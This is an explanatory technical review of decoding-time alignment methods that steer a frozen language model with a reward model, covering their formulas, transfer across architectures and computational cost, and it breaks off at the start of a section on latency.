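# Decoding-time alignment across model architectures: transfer and cost

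## How can a reward model change what a finished model writes?

Decoding-time alignment methods steer a language model, called the base model, while it generates text. Developers more often align a model by training it, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until its answers come closer to what people prefer. Decoding-time methods leave the base model's weights frozen and use a second model, the guide, to influence which words end up in the answer. The guide is usually a reward model, which scores how good a response is.

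The standard method of alignment by training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the three steps that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune a language model on about 10,000 example answers. They then train a reward model on comparisons between answers to about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Decoding-time alignment typically keeps the reward model but skips this final step.

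### How a language model generates text

A language model processes text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a tokenizer, which fixes how text splits into tokens, and models from different developers often split the same sentence differently. One run of the model over its input, a forward pass, yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Decoding software then picks a token and appends it to the text. It can take the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities, with a temperature setting that controls how random the draw is. The cycle repeats until the software picks a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, write the probability of a whole response as a product of next-token probabilities:

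p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here x is the prompt, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the response y. The prefix is the prompt followed by the tokens written so far.

The software running this loop can raise some of the model's probabilities and lower others, or generate several answers and discard most of them, without changing the model's weights. A guide acts at this stage, after the model produces its probabilities and before the software makes the final choice.

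Generation has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. For each token it computes two sets of numbers, the keys and values, which the software stores in the KV cache because the model needs them for every later token. In the second phase, the model writes one token at a time. It processes only the newest token and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache instead of recomputing them. Every step still uses all of the model's parameters (*Breaking the Boundaries of Long-Context LLM Inference*, 2025).

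The cache saves time but takes memory. In *Stream2LLM*, Bachkaniwala, Luo and colleagues (2026) calculate how much for Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each of its 32 layers stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and another 1,024 for its value. At two bytes per number, that is 128 kilobytes per token, or about 4 gigabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens. A guidance method that tries several continuations needs cache space for each, and a guide of the same design needs its own cache.

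### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build one from a language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how they replace the last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that turns the model's internal state at the final token into a score. The training can be modest. For *OR Else* (2026), researchers froze a one-billion-parameter Llama model and trained only a small network on top of it, with about a million parameters, on 8,000 pairs of responses.

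Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns their scores into a probability that the preferred response y⁺ beats the rejected response y⁻:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If both responses score the same, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.693. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss drops to 0.127. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.127. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, and the pairs scored in the wrong order have the most influence on how the parameters change.

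The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for that prompt would not change the loss, so a reward of 3 means little by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a short proof of this. It also cautions that the Bradley-Terry model, which researchers use because it yields a simple loss, does not capture every reason why people prefer one answer to another.

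### The distribution that most methods aim for

The obvious use of a reward model is to look for the response with the highest score. But reward models make mistakes, and a hard enough search will find responses that score well because of those mistakes. RLHF therefore aims for a compromise, and most decoding-time methods have adopted it. They seek a high average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the base model's. This problem has an exact solution, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, use as their starting point:

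target(y | x) = base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the base model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia, and the base model can give only three answers. The last three columns hold the target probabilities for three values of β.

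| Response | Base probability | Reward | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes." | 0.60 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| "No." | 0.30 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "No, the mixture gives off a toxic gas." | 0.10 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1 the three multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the column in the table. The average reward is 0.50 for the base model, 0.60 at β = 5, 1.06 at β = 1 and 1.59 at β = 0.5. A large β keeps the output close to the base model, and as β approaches zero all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward, so the guidance strength is 1/β. Notation varies between papers. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the reward by β, so a larger β means stronger guidance there.

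In the formula, a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels out, so it does not matter that training does not fix the zero point of the reward scale. The spread of the scores does matter. If one reward model's scores are twice as far apart as another's, it needs twice the β for the same effect, so a β that works with one reward model may be far too strong with another. A response with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, so the reward model can only shift probability among responses the base model could already have written. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) therefore describes the frozen model as a prior over full responses.

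Best-of-N generates N full responses and keeps the one with the highest score. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), the result does not necessarily approximate the tilted distribution.

### The problem of unfinished responses

The target concerns finished responses, but the base model writes one token at a time, so there is no finished response to score when the software picks the first token. In the bleach example, the target at β = 1 gives "No" a probability of 0.72 as the first word, compared with 0.40 under the base model. Calculating the 0.72 required knowing the reward of every possible response, which is easy when there are three. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens, and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that the exact next-token probabilities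 are intractable for this reason.

A reward model trained on full responses can also be used to score unfinished text, but ordinary training does not guarantee that those scores are sensible. Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model can fit the comparisons between full responses perfectly and still assign any value to a partial one. In their example, the model returns zero for every partial response and the right score once the last token is in place. This model has the lowest possible training loss, but it would guide only the choice of the last token.

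A reward model trained in the usual way can judge complete responses well but do little better than chance on partial ones. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured how often several such models scored the preferred response above the rejected one. A model built on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 was right for 90.3% of pairs when it had the complete responses, but for only 52.0% when it had the first half of each, where guessing gives 50%. A version with 32 billion parameters was right for 60.1% of pairs on the half-responses. When Nikulkov added terms to the training loss that pull the score at each token towards the final score, the larger model's accuracy on half-responses rose to 88.9%, so the half-responses did contain useful information that the usual training had not taught the model to use.

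Other measurements give more support to the shortcut of scoring partial responses. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, generated responses of up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32 and compared the partial scores with the final ones. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. I would not rely on the second figure, because the test used 50 prompts and because, by the end of the third block, the model has written 96 of at most 128 tokens.

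Candidate responses differ most in score in the early blocks, where partial scores are least reliable. Reliability also depends on where the text is cut. Li and colleagues found that reward models stay accurate on partial text if it stops at the end of a semantically complete segment.

A better score for a prefix is its value, the average reward of the finished responses that a given model would write from it. In the bleach example, the base model follows "No" with a full stop three times out of four, so the value of "No" is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25, while the value of "Yes" is 0. A value function is a model that estimates this average. Chittepu and colleagues compared three methods that steer token by token, and the one with a trained value function did best, which they attribute to the way it scores prefixes. All three scored lower than the unguided model on helpfulness when a separate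 reward model judged them, although their answers were less harmful.

Scoring a prefix by its average reward can also mislead the guide. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which one prefix is equally likely to lead to the best response (reward 6) or a terrible one (reward −6), so its average is 0. Another prefix always leads to a reward of 4, so the guide favours it and misses the best response. The paper proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible completion instead. That makes sense if the guide keeps steering and can avoid the terrible response, but if the base model finishes the response alone, the average is the correct forecast.

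A value function may not be reusable with another model, because it predicts how one particular model will complete a prefix and a different model may complete it differently. Nikulkov found that such a shift hurt accuracy on partial responses no more than on full ones, which is encouraging, but the predictions still depend on which model completes the prefix.

### Why leave the model frozen?

The main attraction is that nobody has to retrain the base model. With RLHF, as Rashid and colleagues point out, developers must retrain the language model whenever the preference data change, and training a reward model takes fewer resources even at equal size. Chittepu and colleagues add that developers may have to repeat the retraining for each application, group of users or new safety requirement. An operator can instead change the guide or its strength from one user to the next, so a medical service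 and a fiction-writing tool could run the same base model with different guides. However, the guide adds work to every response, and in the experiments by Chittepu and colleagues a fine-tuned model still had the best balance between helpfulness and safety.

The other attraction is that one reward model might guide many language models. In their 2024 paper, Rashid and colleagues describe reward models as modular parts that can guide any base model, and Wang and colleagues call inference-time methods typically model-agnostic. Quamar and colleagues provide some support for this, having used one reward model of 0.3 billion parameters to improve the harmlessness of eight language models from several families. But all eight were text models with about seven or eight billion parameters, so the study left most kinds of difference between models untested.

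### Four meanings of "a new architecture"

Transfer means using a guide, without retraining it, on a base model other than the one its developers built it for. A method that trains a fresh guide for every base model can work on many architectures even if no single guide transfers. The new base model may differ from the old one in four ways:

- It may be larger or smaller. Models of one family often share a tokenizer, so the guide's scores still line up with the base model's tokens. The way the model completes a given prefix may change.
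- It may come from another family and have another tokenizer. A reward model that scores plain text can cope, because software can turn the tokens back into text and split it again. A guide that scores each token in its own vocabulary has no direct counterpart for some of the base model's tokens.
- It may take another kind of input. A vision-language model answers questions about images, and a guide that processes only text can assess the wording of a caption but cannot check it against the picture.
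- It may generate text in another way. Diffusion language models start from masked or noisy text and fill it in over several rounds, so there may be no left-to-right prefix to score. The difficulty with unfinished output remains. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes it for image generation, where the reward applies to the final image and it is hard to tell how the intermediate steps should change.

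## Where does the reward enter the generation of text?

Decoding-time methods differ mainly in how much text the reward model scores at a time. Some methods score every candidate for the next token, others score a phrase or a block of text, and the simplest scores several finished responses. This choice determines how much unfinished text the reward model has to score and how much computation each word of the answer requires. Researchers developed the basic methods in 2023 and 2024, and later work mostly refines them or uses them as baselines.

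### Scoring each candidate token

The most direct approach is to apply the reward model before the base model generates each token. The software appends each plausible next token to the prefix, runs the reward model on every resulting text, and raises the probability of the tokens that score well. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, used this approach to stop language models from producing toxic text and to control whether a text sounds positive or negative. Their method, RAD, is a form of weighted decoding, an older family of methods in which an auxiliary model adjusts token probabilities during generation.

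At each step, the software takes the k tokens with the highest base probabilities and reweights them:

new probability of v ∝ base(v | prefix) · exp(w · r(prefix, v))

The sign ∝ means that the software then rescales the results to add up to one. The weight w is the guidance strength and equals 1/β in the target formula. RAD's rewards lie between 0 and 1. If two candidates have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 0.2 and 0.9, then at w = 2 their probabilities become 0.27 and 0.73.

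RAD's reward model is a version of GPT-2 Small. For the toxicity task, Deng and Raffel fine-tuned it on two million comments with human ratings from 0 to 1. Each rating applies to a whole comment, but the model learns to predict it after every token. The training loss weights each prediction's squared error in proportion to the number of tokens so far, so the weights in a three-token comment are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. This trains the model to score unfinished text, which an ordinary reward model isn't trained to do.

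RAD also avoids rereading the prefix for every candidate. Its reward model is causal, so its internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Appending a candidate doesn't change the earlier states, so RAD can cache them, as the base model does, and process only the new token. Scoring 20 candidates at each of 100 steps therefore means processing 2,000 tokens, compared with 101,000 if the reward model reread the growing response for every candidate. In general, for k candidates and m steps, the number of tokens processed falls from the order of km² to the order of km. A model that reads in both directions cannot save work this way, because each new token changes the states of all the earlier ones.

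Deng and Raffel tested RAD on GPT-2 Large with sentence openings that can lead to toxic text. The model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening, and RAD had the lowest average maximum toxicity of all the methods compared, including those that retrain the base model. But the continuations were short, and toxicity and sentiment are fairly easy targets because a few words often reveal them. The reward model's computation and memory also grow in proportion to the number of candidates.

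Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, applied the same idea to helpfulness and harmlessness. They used an ordinary reward model, which they had trained on comparisons between complete responses. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowd workers chose the better of two replies in a conversation. ARGS scores each of the k most probable tokens as follows:

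score(v) = LM(v | prefix) + w · r(prefix, v)

Here LM is the base model's output for the token. If that output is a log probability, the formula amounts to RAD's rule on a logarithmic scale. The greedy version of ARGS picks the token with the highest score. A second version draws a token at random, using a temperature setting that controls how strongly it favors high-scoring tokens.

With a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, k = 10 and w = 1.5, greedy ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding. The same reward model guided generation and scored the results, so this gain shows little more than that the steering worked. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated ARGS at least as good in 64.33% of comparisons. Raising w increased the average reward up to a point, after which the reward fell and the answers became less coherent. Khanov and colleagues suspect that strong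 guidance favours tokens with a high immediate reward at the expense of the rest of the answer. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 40 made little difference.

ARGS is weak because ordinary training does not constrain a reward model's scores for unfinished text. One possible repair is to train the model on prefixes as well, by cutting both responses in a pair to the same length and assuming that the better response has the better beginning. Rashid and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and showed a year later how it can go wrong. Suppose the dataset contains three comparisons, in which response A beats B, B beats C, and B beats D. Responses A, C and D start with the same words, while B starts differently. The shared beginning then wins once against B's beginning and loses twice. A perfectly trained model gives the shared beginning a one-in-three chance of being better, so it steers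 generation away from the only opening that leads to A, the best response.

### Completing each candidate before scoring it

A reward model doesn't have to score unfinished text if another model completes the text first. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal et al., 2024) does this for every candidate token. In reinforcement learning, Q is the expected final reward after a particular action, here the choice of a token.

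The estimate depends on which model writes the completion. Completions by the base model show what would happen if guidance stopped after this token, but guidance continues for later tokens. Transfer Q therefore uses completions from an already aligned model. In the main experiments, these models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

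At each step, the software takes ten candidate tokens from the aligned model and has that model complete the response from each one. The reward model scores the ten finished responses. The software then multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(score/α), where a smaller α means stronger guidance, and draws the next token from the reweighted candidates. It repeats this for each later token. If every completion runs to the full length, a 128-token answer requires about 81,000 tokens of trial text.

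The "transfer" in the name is between rewards and has nothing to do with moving a guide to a new architecture. In direct transfer, the aligned model's developers trained it for the same reward that the user now wants. In indirect transfer, they trained it for a different one, and the method has to correct for this. According to the target formula, the aligned model's distribution is the base model's distribution times exp(r_old/β), up to a constant, and the distribution the user wants has r_new in place of r_old. Dividing one by the other removes the base model:

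wanted(y | x) = aligned(y | x) · exp((r_new(x, y) − r_old(x, y))/β) · constant

At β = 1, a completion that scores one point higher under the new reward than under the old one has its weight multiplied by 2.72 before normalisation. The derivation assumes that the aligned model is the exact solution to its training problem, which real fine-tuned models only approximate.

GPT-4 compared Transfer Q with the DPO model alone on 300 prompts in each of three test set-ups, and judged Transfer Q better than or equal to the DPO model in 70 to 77% of cases. The search thus improved on a model that was already aligned. The method's main limitation is that it needs a model that has already gone through preference training, because the final sampling rule starts from that model's probabilities. The score for each candidate is also noisy, because it is based on a single completion.

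### Scoring every next token in one pass

A guide with an output layer like a language model's can score all possible next tokens at once, without reading each candidate as input.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a value function for the base model, which they call a prefix scorer. The sampling rule has the same form as RAD's, with this value V in place of the reward:

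new probability of v ∝ base(v | prefix) · exp(w · V(prefix, v))

Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule is the unique best way to choose the next token when the goal is to maximize expected value minus a KL penalty on that one choice. The target formula comes from a less restrictive problem, in which the penalty applies to complete responses.

The scorer is trained in two ways. The first follows an earlier method, FUDGE. The base model writes many responses, and each response's final reward becomes the training target for all its prefixes. For any prefix, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean reward of the responses that begin with it, so the scorer learns the value 1.25 for "No" in the bleach example.

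The second way, CD-Q, trains the scorer to match its own estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The actual reward enters only at the end of a response, and repeated training carries it back to earlier prefixes. CD-Q can use any existing collection of responses, but it needs the base model's next-token probabilities during training.

The number of scorer calls depends on the scorer's design. Mudgal and colleagues describe one call per generated token, whereas Rashid and colleagues count one call per candidate because they treat the candidate as part of the scorer's input.

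On test pairs from HH-RLHF, the prefix scorer identified the preferred response 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train it. Steering token by token brought little improvement in helpfulness and harmlessness. It worked much better when the reward was the length of the response, giving a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than DPO.

The reward model that Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2025 has one output for every token in the vocabulary and scores each prefix by its best possible completion. Searching through all completions is impossible, but it is enough to impose a condition on neighbouring steps:

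V(prefix) = maximum over v of V(prefix, v)

If this condition holds at every step, each prefix's score equals the best final score that can be reached from it. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and the squared difference between the two sides of the condition. The one-pass design makes this training practical, because a conventional reward model would need a separate pass for every token in the vocabulary to find the maximum.

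On summaries of Reddit posts, this method earned an average reward of 2.05 from a separate reward model, compared with 1.46 for ARGS, 1.15 for Controlled Decoding and 2.08 for DPO. On HH-RLHF dialogues it scored 1.80 and DPO 1.73, but that difference is too small to be meaningful with only 50 samples and standard errors of almost 0.2. Rashid and colleagues also prove that, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, their training never ranks a prefix of the best response below another prefix. In practice, training data contain only a few continuations of each prefix, while the maximum is taken over the whole vocabulary, so one overestimated token can inflate the score of everything before it.

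Scoring all tokens at once also limits which rewards a guide can represent. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, examine this limit with a one-pass version of RAD. The original RAD feeds each candidate through all the layers of the reward model. The one-pass version processes only the prefix, which it condenses into a vector h of d numbers, and scores a token v as

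r(v | prefix) = ⟨h, u⟩ + ⟨h, M e(v)⟩

The vector e(v) represents the token, and training sets the vector u and the matrix M. The angle brackets denote a dot product. The first term is the score of the prefix alone, and the second is the change that the token brings. Since the first term is the same for every candidate, it doesn't affect which token the software picks. It helps in training, where an extra loss pushes the second term towards zero for randomly chosen tokens, so that the guide leaves the base model's probabilities almost unchanged when there is no evidence about a token.

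The ideal scores form a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each token. The one-pass model can produce only tables of rank d or lower, in which every row is a weighted sum of at most d basic rows. For GPT-2 Small, d is less than 800, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Some simple rules require a higher rank. If each of 1,000 first names may appear only with its own surname, no row is a weighted sum of the others, so the rank is 1,000.

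For toxicity and sentiment, the rank limit did not matter in practice. The original RAD model's scores tended to form tables of rank below d, although its design allowed higher ranks. When Troshin and colleagues trained the one-pass model to imitate those scores, it matched the original on toxicity and did slightly better on sentiment. Training it on the human ratings instead made the detoxified text slightly less fluent. These results may not extend to general preferences, because the quality of a long answer probably depends more on context than toxicity does.

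### GenARM: a reward model in the form of a language model

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, use a language model as the guide and treat its log probabilities as rewards. If g stands for the guide's probabilities, the reward of a response is

r(x, y) = log g(y₁ | x) + log g(y₂ | x, y₁) + log g(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Each token contributes its own term, so a partial response has a well-defined score. Xu and colleagues call this design an autoregressive reward model. Its training data are the usual comparisons between complete responses, and its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the sum above as the score:

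loss = −log σ(b · log g(y⁺ | x) − b · log g(y⁻ | x))

The constant b sets the scale and was 0.05 in the HH-RLHF experiment. If the preferred response has a log probability of −20 and the rejected one −30, the scaled difference is 0.5. The model gives the preferred response a 62% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.474. Nobody has to label individual tokens. In one illustration, a guide that Xu and colleagues trained on harmlessness comparisons gave "respect" and "kind" higher rewards than "ignore" and "cruel" in answers about how to deal with people who disagree.

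During generation, the software runs both models on the prefix and multiplies their probabilities:

new probability of v ∝ base(v | prefix) · g(v | prefix)^(1/β)

Suppose the base model gives "ignore", "respect" and "avoid" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the guide gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. At β = 1 the products are 0.05, 0.18 and 0.06, which rescale to 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. Each step takes one forward pass through each model, and the two models must have the same vocabulary. An operator can multiply in several guides, for instance one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each with its own exponent, and can change the balance between them without retraining.

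Log probabilities look like a restrictive kind of reward, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one. Xu and colleagues prove that this does not rule out any target distribution. For any reward r, one can define

g(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, z))

where the sum runs over all responses z. The logarithm of g equals r minus a term that depends only on the prompt, and such a term cancels out of both the Bradley-Terry probabilities and the target distribution. In the bleach example, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Their logarithms are −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41, which are the original rewards minus 2.41. Any target that an ordinary reward model can define is therefore also open to an autoregressive one.

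The theorem shows that a suitable g exists, but training may not find it. Troshin and colleagues add that the theorem does not account for the rank limit of real output layers. The sampling rule also differs from the target formula, because it rescales the probabilities at every token, while the formula rescales them once, over complete responses. In the bleach example, even with the exact g, the rule gives "No" a probability of 0.87 as the first word, while the target at β = 1 gives it 0.72. The rule's value is higher because the guide's probability for "No" includes the long explanation at full weight, although the base model seldom writes it. The sampling rule therefore only approximates the target, and only experiments can show how well it works.

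The main quality test used HH-RLHF and a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Xu and colleagues trained both GenARM's guide and a DPO model from this LLaMA model, on the same comparisons. GPT-4 then judged responses to 300 prompts, with each response limited to 128 tokens. The last column counts each tie as half a win.

| Comparison | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) | Score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
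| GenARM against DPO | 48.00 | 6.89 | 45.11 | 51.44 |
| GenARM against ARGS | 65.33 | 8.22 | 26.44 | 69.44 |
| GenARM against Transfer Q | 66.22 | 5.89 | 27.89 | 69.17 |
| ARGS against DPO | 24.44 | 4.89 | 70.67 | 26.89 |
| Transfer Q against DPO | 31.00 | 5.44 | 63.56 | 33.72 |

GenARM clearly beat ARGS but drew with DPO. With 300 prompts, chance alone can move a score by about five percentage points in either direction. A draw is still a good result for a method that leaves the base model frozen, since ARGS and Transfer Q both did badly against DPO. In a separate experiment with different models, Xu and colleagues found that ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses grew longer, which fits the concern about scoring unfinished text.

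The result for Transfer Q conflicts with the original Transfer Q paper, where the method usually beat DPO. Part of the reason may be that Xu and colleagues generated only 20 more tokens per candidate to save computation, so the reward model was still scoring partial responses.

### Scoring segments

A single token often reveals little about where a sentence is going, so segment methods accept or reject a stretch of text after the base model has written it without guidance.

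In the simplest version, the base model writes K alternative blocks of M tokens, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from there. When Mudgal and colleagues tried this with their prefix scorer, it substantially improved helpfulness and harmlessness, while token-by-token steering had done little. Longer blocks, up to the tested maximum of 32 tokens, gave a better trade-off between quality and KL divergence. When the reward was response length, choosing among six blocks at a time did about as well as choosing among 50 complete responses.

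A block of fixed length can end in the middle of a phrase. CARDS, the method of Li and colleagues, instead decides where to cut from the base model's uncertainty about the next token, which it measures by the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

Within a phrase, the next token is often nearly certain. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03, the entropy is 0.13. More tokens are plausible at the start of a new phrase, and four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. When the entropy reaches a fixed threshold, the software ends the segment just before the uncertain token. It also ends any segment that reaches a length limit, such as 32 tokens.

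The reward model then scores the prompt and the response up to the end of the new segment, and the software accepts the segment with probability

min(1, exp((r − τ)/β))

Here τ is a reward threshold. A segment that reaches the threshold always passes. One that falls a point short has a 37% chance of passing at β = 1 and a 14% chance at β = 0.5. If the software rejects the segment, the base model writes another from the same position. Longer prefixes tend to score higher, so the threshold rises steadily as the response grows. It starts slightly above the score of the prompt alone and ends at the operator's target score for the finished response.

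CARDS is a relaxed form of rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution that one cannot sample directly. The exact form would set τ to the highest possible reward, but it might then reject almost every segment. With a lower τ, a segment just above the threshold passes as easily as an excellent one, so the output no longer follows the target exactly. Varying segment lengths also make it hard to process many responses in parallel, which Li and colleagues list as an open problem.

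Estimates of the quality of CARDS differ widely. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as those of a DPO model in 79% of comparisons with a LLaMA-7B base model. In tests by Xu and colleagues, also with a LLaMA-7B model, the figure was 46%, and GenARM beat CARDS with a score of 57.27%. A comparison with DPO depends heavily on how well the DPO model was trained, so figures from different papers do not give a reliable ranking.

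Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, question the premise behind CARDS, which is Li and colleagues' finding that a reward model's scores for complete segments predict the final score well. Qiu and colleagues scored responses of more than 128 tokens, longer than those in the CARDS tests, after a third of their length. Even when the text stopped at the end of a complete segment, these scores correlated little with the final ones.

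TreeBoN therefore scores partial responses with a DPO model instead. For each token, it compares the probability under the DPO model with the probability under the model before DPO training. A ratio above one means that preference training made the token more likely. The score of a partial response is a weighted sum of the logarithms:

score = Σ (1/t) · log(dpo(yₜ | prefix) / original(yₜ | prefix))

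The factor 1/t gives the most weight to the earliest tokens. In tests of several scoring formulas, this one led to the best results.

The search proceeds in layers. With a limit of 384 tokens and the default four layers, the base model first writes 128 beginnings of 96 tokens each. The software keeps the 32 highest-scoring beginnings and has the base model continue each in four different ways, which brings the number back to 128. After the last layer, an ordinary reward model picks the best of the 128 complete responses. The base model writes as many tokens as it would for 128 independent responses, but three quarters of them continue beginnings that already scored well.

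In GPT-4's judgement, TreeBoN won roughly 60 to 65% of comparisons with best-of-128 on four datasets, with 100 prompts from each. With only eight beginnings and about 6% of the computation, it won 55%, although 100 prompts are too few to give much confidence in that margin. TreeBoN needs a DPO model as its guide, so a compatible model must already have been trained on preferences. Pruning is also final, so a response that starts badly cannot recover.

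### Scoring whole responses

Best-of-N samples N complete responses, the kind of text the reward model was built to judge, and keeps the one it scores highest. The method needs neither the base model's probabilities nor a value function, and the base model and reward model can use different tokenizers.

Best-of-N uses the reward model only to select among responses that the base model has written. In the bleach example, the base model gives the full explanation 10% of the time, so the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, in four attempts and 81% in sixteen. With four attempts, best-of-N returns the explanation, which is the best answer, with the same probability as the target at β = 1, but the other probabilities differ. Best-of-N returns "Yes." with a probability of 0.13 and "No." with 0.53, whereas the target assigns them 0.28 and 0.38.

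The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.86 for N = 128. At large N, each doubling of N adds only about 0.7 to this limit but doubles the number of tokens the base model generates.

Best-of-N is nevertheless hard to beat. In experiments by Mudgal and colleagues, neither token-by-token nor block-by-block guidance matched it on helpfulness and harmlessness at the same KL divergence. Xu and colleagues found that GenARM beat best-of-16 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts, but they did not hold the KL divergence equal. The guides also differed. Mudgal and colleagues trained theirs to predict another reward model's scores, and it lost accuracy in the process, while GenARM's was trained directly on the preference data.

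Best-of-N also cannot show the user any text until the base model has finished all N responses and the reward model has scored them. Block-by-block guidance can show each block right after choosing it.

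## How much time and memory does guidance add?

Guided generation takes more time and memory than ordinary generation because a second model has to run and because some methods write text that the user never sees. It adds forward passes through both the base model and the guide, uses memory for the guide's weights and a second KV cache, and takes up space on the graphics processor (GPU) that could have served other users. Most published comparisons cover only the number of passes or the total time. Two research groups timed the same method with the same models and got results that differ by a factor of 18, so even the published times are hard to use.

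### Counting forward passes

After processing the prompt, an unguided model needs 128 forward passes to write 128 tokens. The table shows how many passes guided methods need for a response of that length. The CARDS and TreeBoN figures are averages that Li and colleagues measured with a LLaMA-7B base model. The other figures are calculated from each method's settings.

| Method | Passes that write text | Passes through the guide |
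| --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 128 | 0 |
| GenARM | 128 | 128 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 |
| ARGS, 10 candidates per token | 128 | 1,280 |
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 |
| ARGS, 40 candidates per token | 128 | 5,120 |
| Transfer Q, 10 candidates, 20 trial tokens each | about 25,700 | 1,280 |

For a 128-token response, ARGS generates each token once but scores 40 candidates per token, which takes 40 × 128 = 5,120 passes through the reward model. Best-of-20 generates 20 complete responses, which takes 20 × 128 = 2,560 passes through the language model, and scores each response once. CARDS generates about 6.5 tokens for every token it keeps and calls the reward model 39 times.

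The number of model passes CARDS needs also depends on how often the reward model rejects a segment, so an operator cannot know it in advance. With Mistral-7B as the base model, the averages fell to 548 base-model passes and 27 reward-model passes. When Li and colleagues switched from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback prompts, the number of base-model passes rose by about a quarter.

Passes differ in how much arithmetic they require. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) uses the common estimate that a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. A base-model pass during generation processes one token, while a reward-model pass in best-of-N processes a whole response, so the 20 scoring passes of best-of-20 cover 2,560 response tokens and 20 copies of the prompt. If the two models are equally large, scoring the responses takes at least as much arithmetic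 as generating them, although it accounts for less than 1% of the passes.

In ARGS, the computation per pass depends on whether the software caches the prefix, as RAD does. The reward model processes 5,120 response tokens with a cache, but without one it processes about 330,000 and also reprocesses the prompt 5,120 times.

The guide has to read the prompt even when it scores every token in a single pass. For a prompt of L tokens and a response of T tokens, if both models process each token once, the total is

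operations ≈ 2 · (N_base + N_guide) · (L + T)

If a user asks for a 100-token summary of a 2,000-token document, 95% of this arithmetic goes into processing the document. A guide as large as the base model doubles the arithmetic for processing the document as well as for generating the summary.

### How passes turn into waiting time

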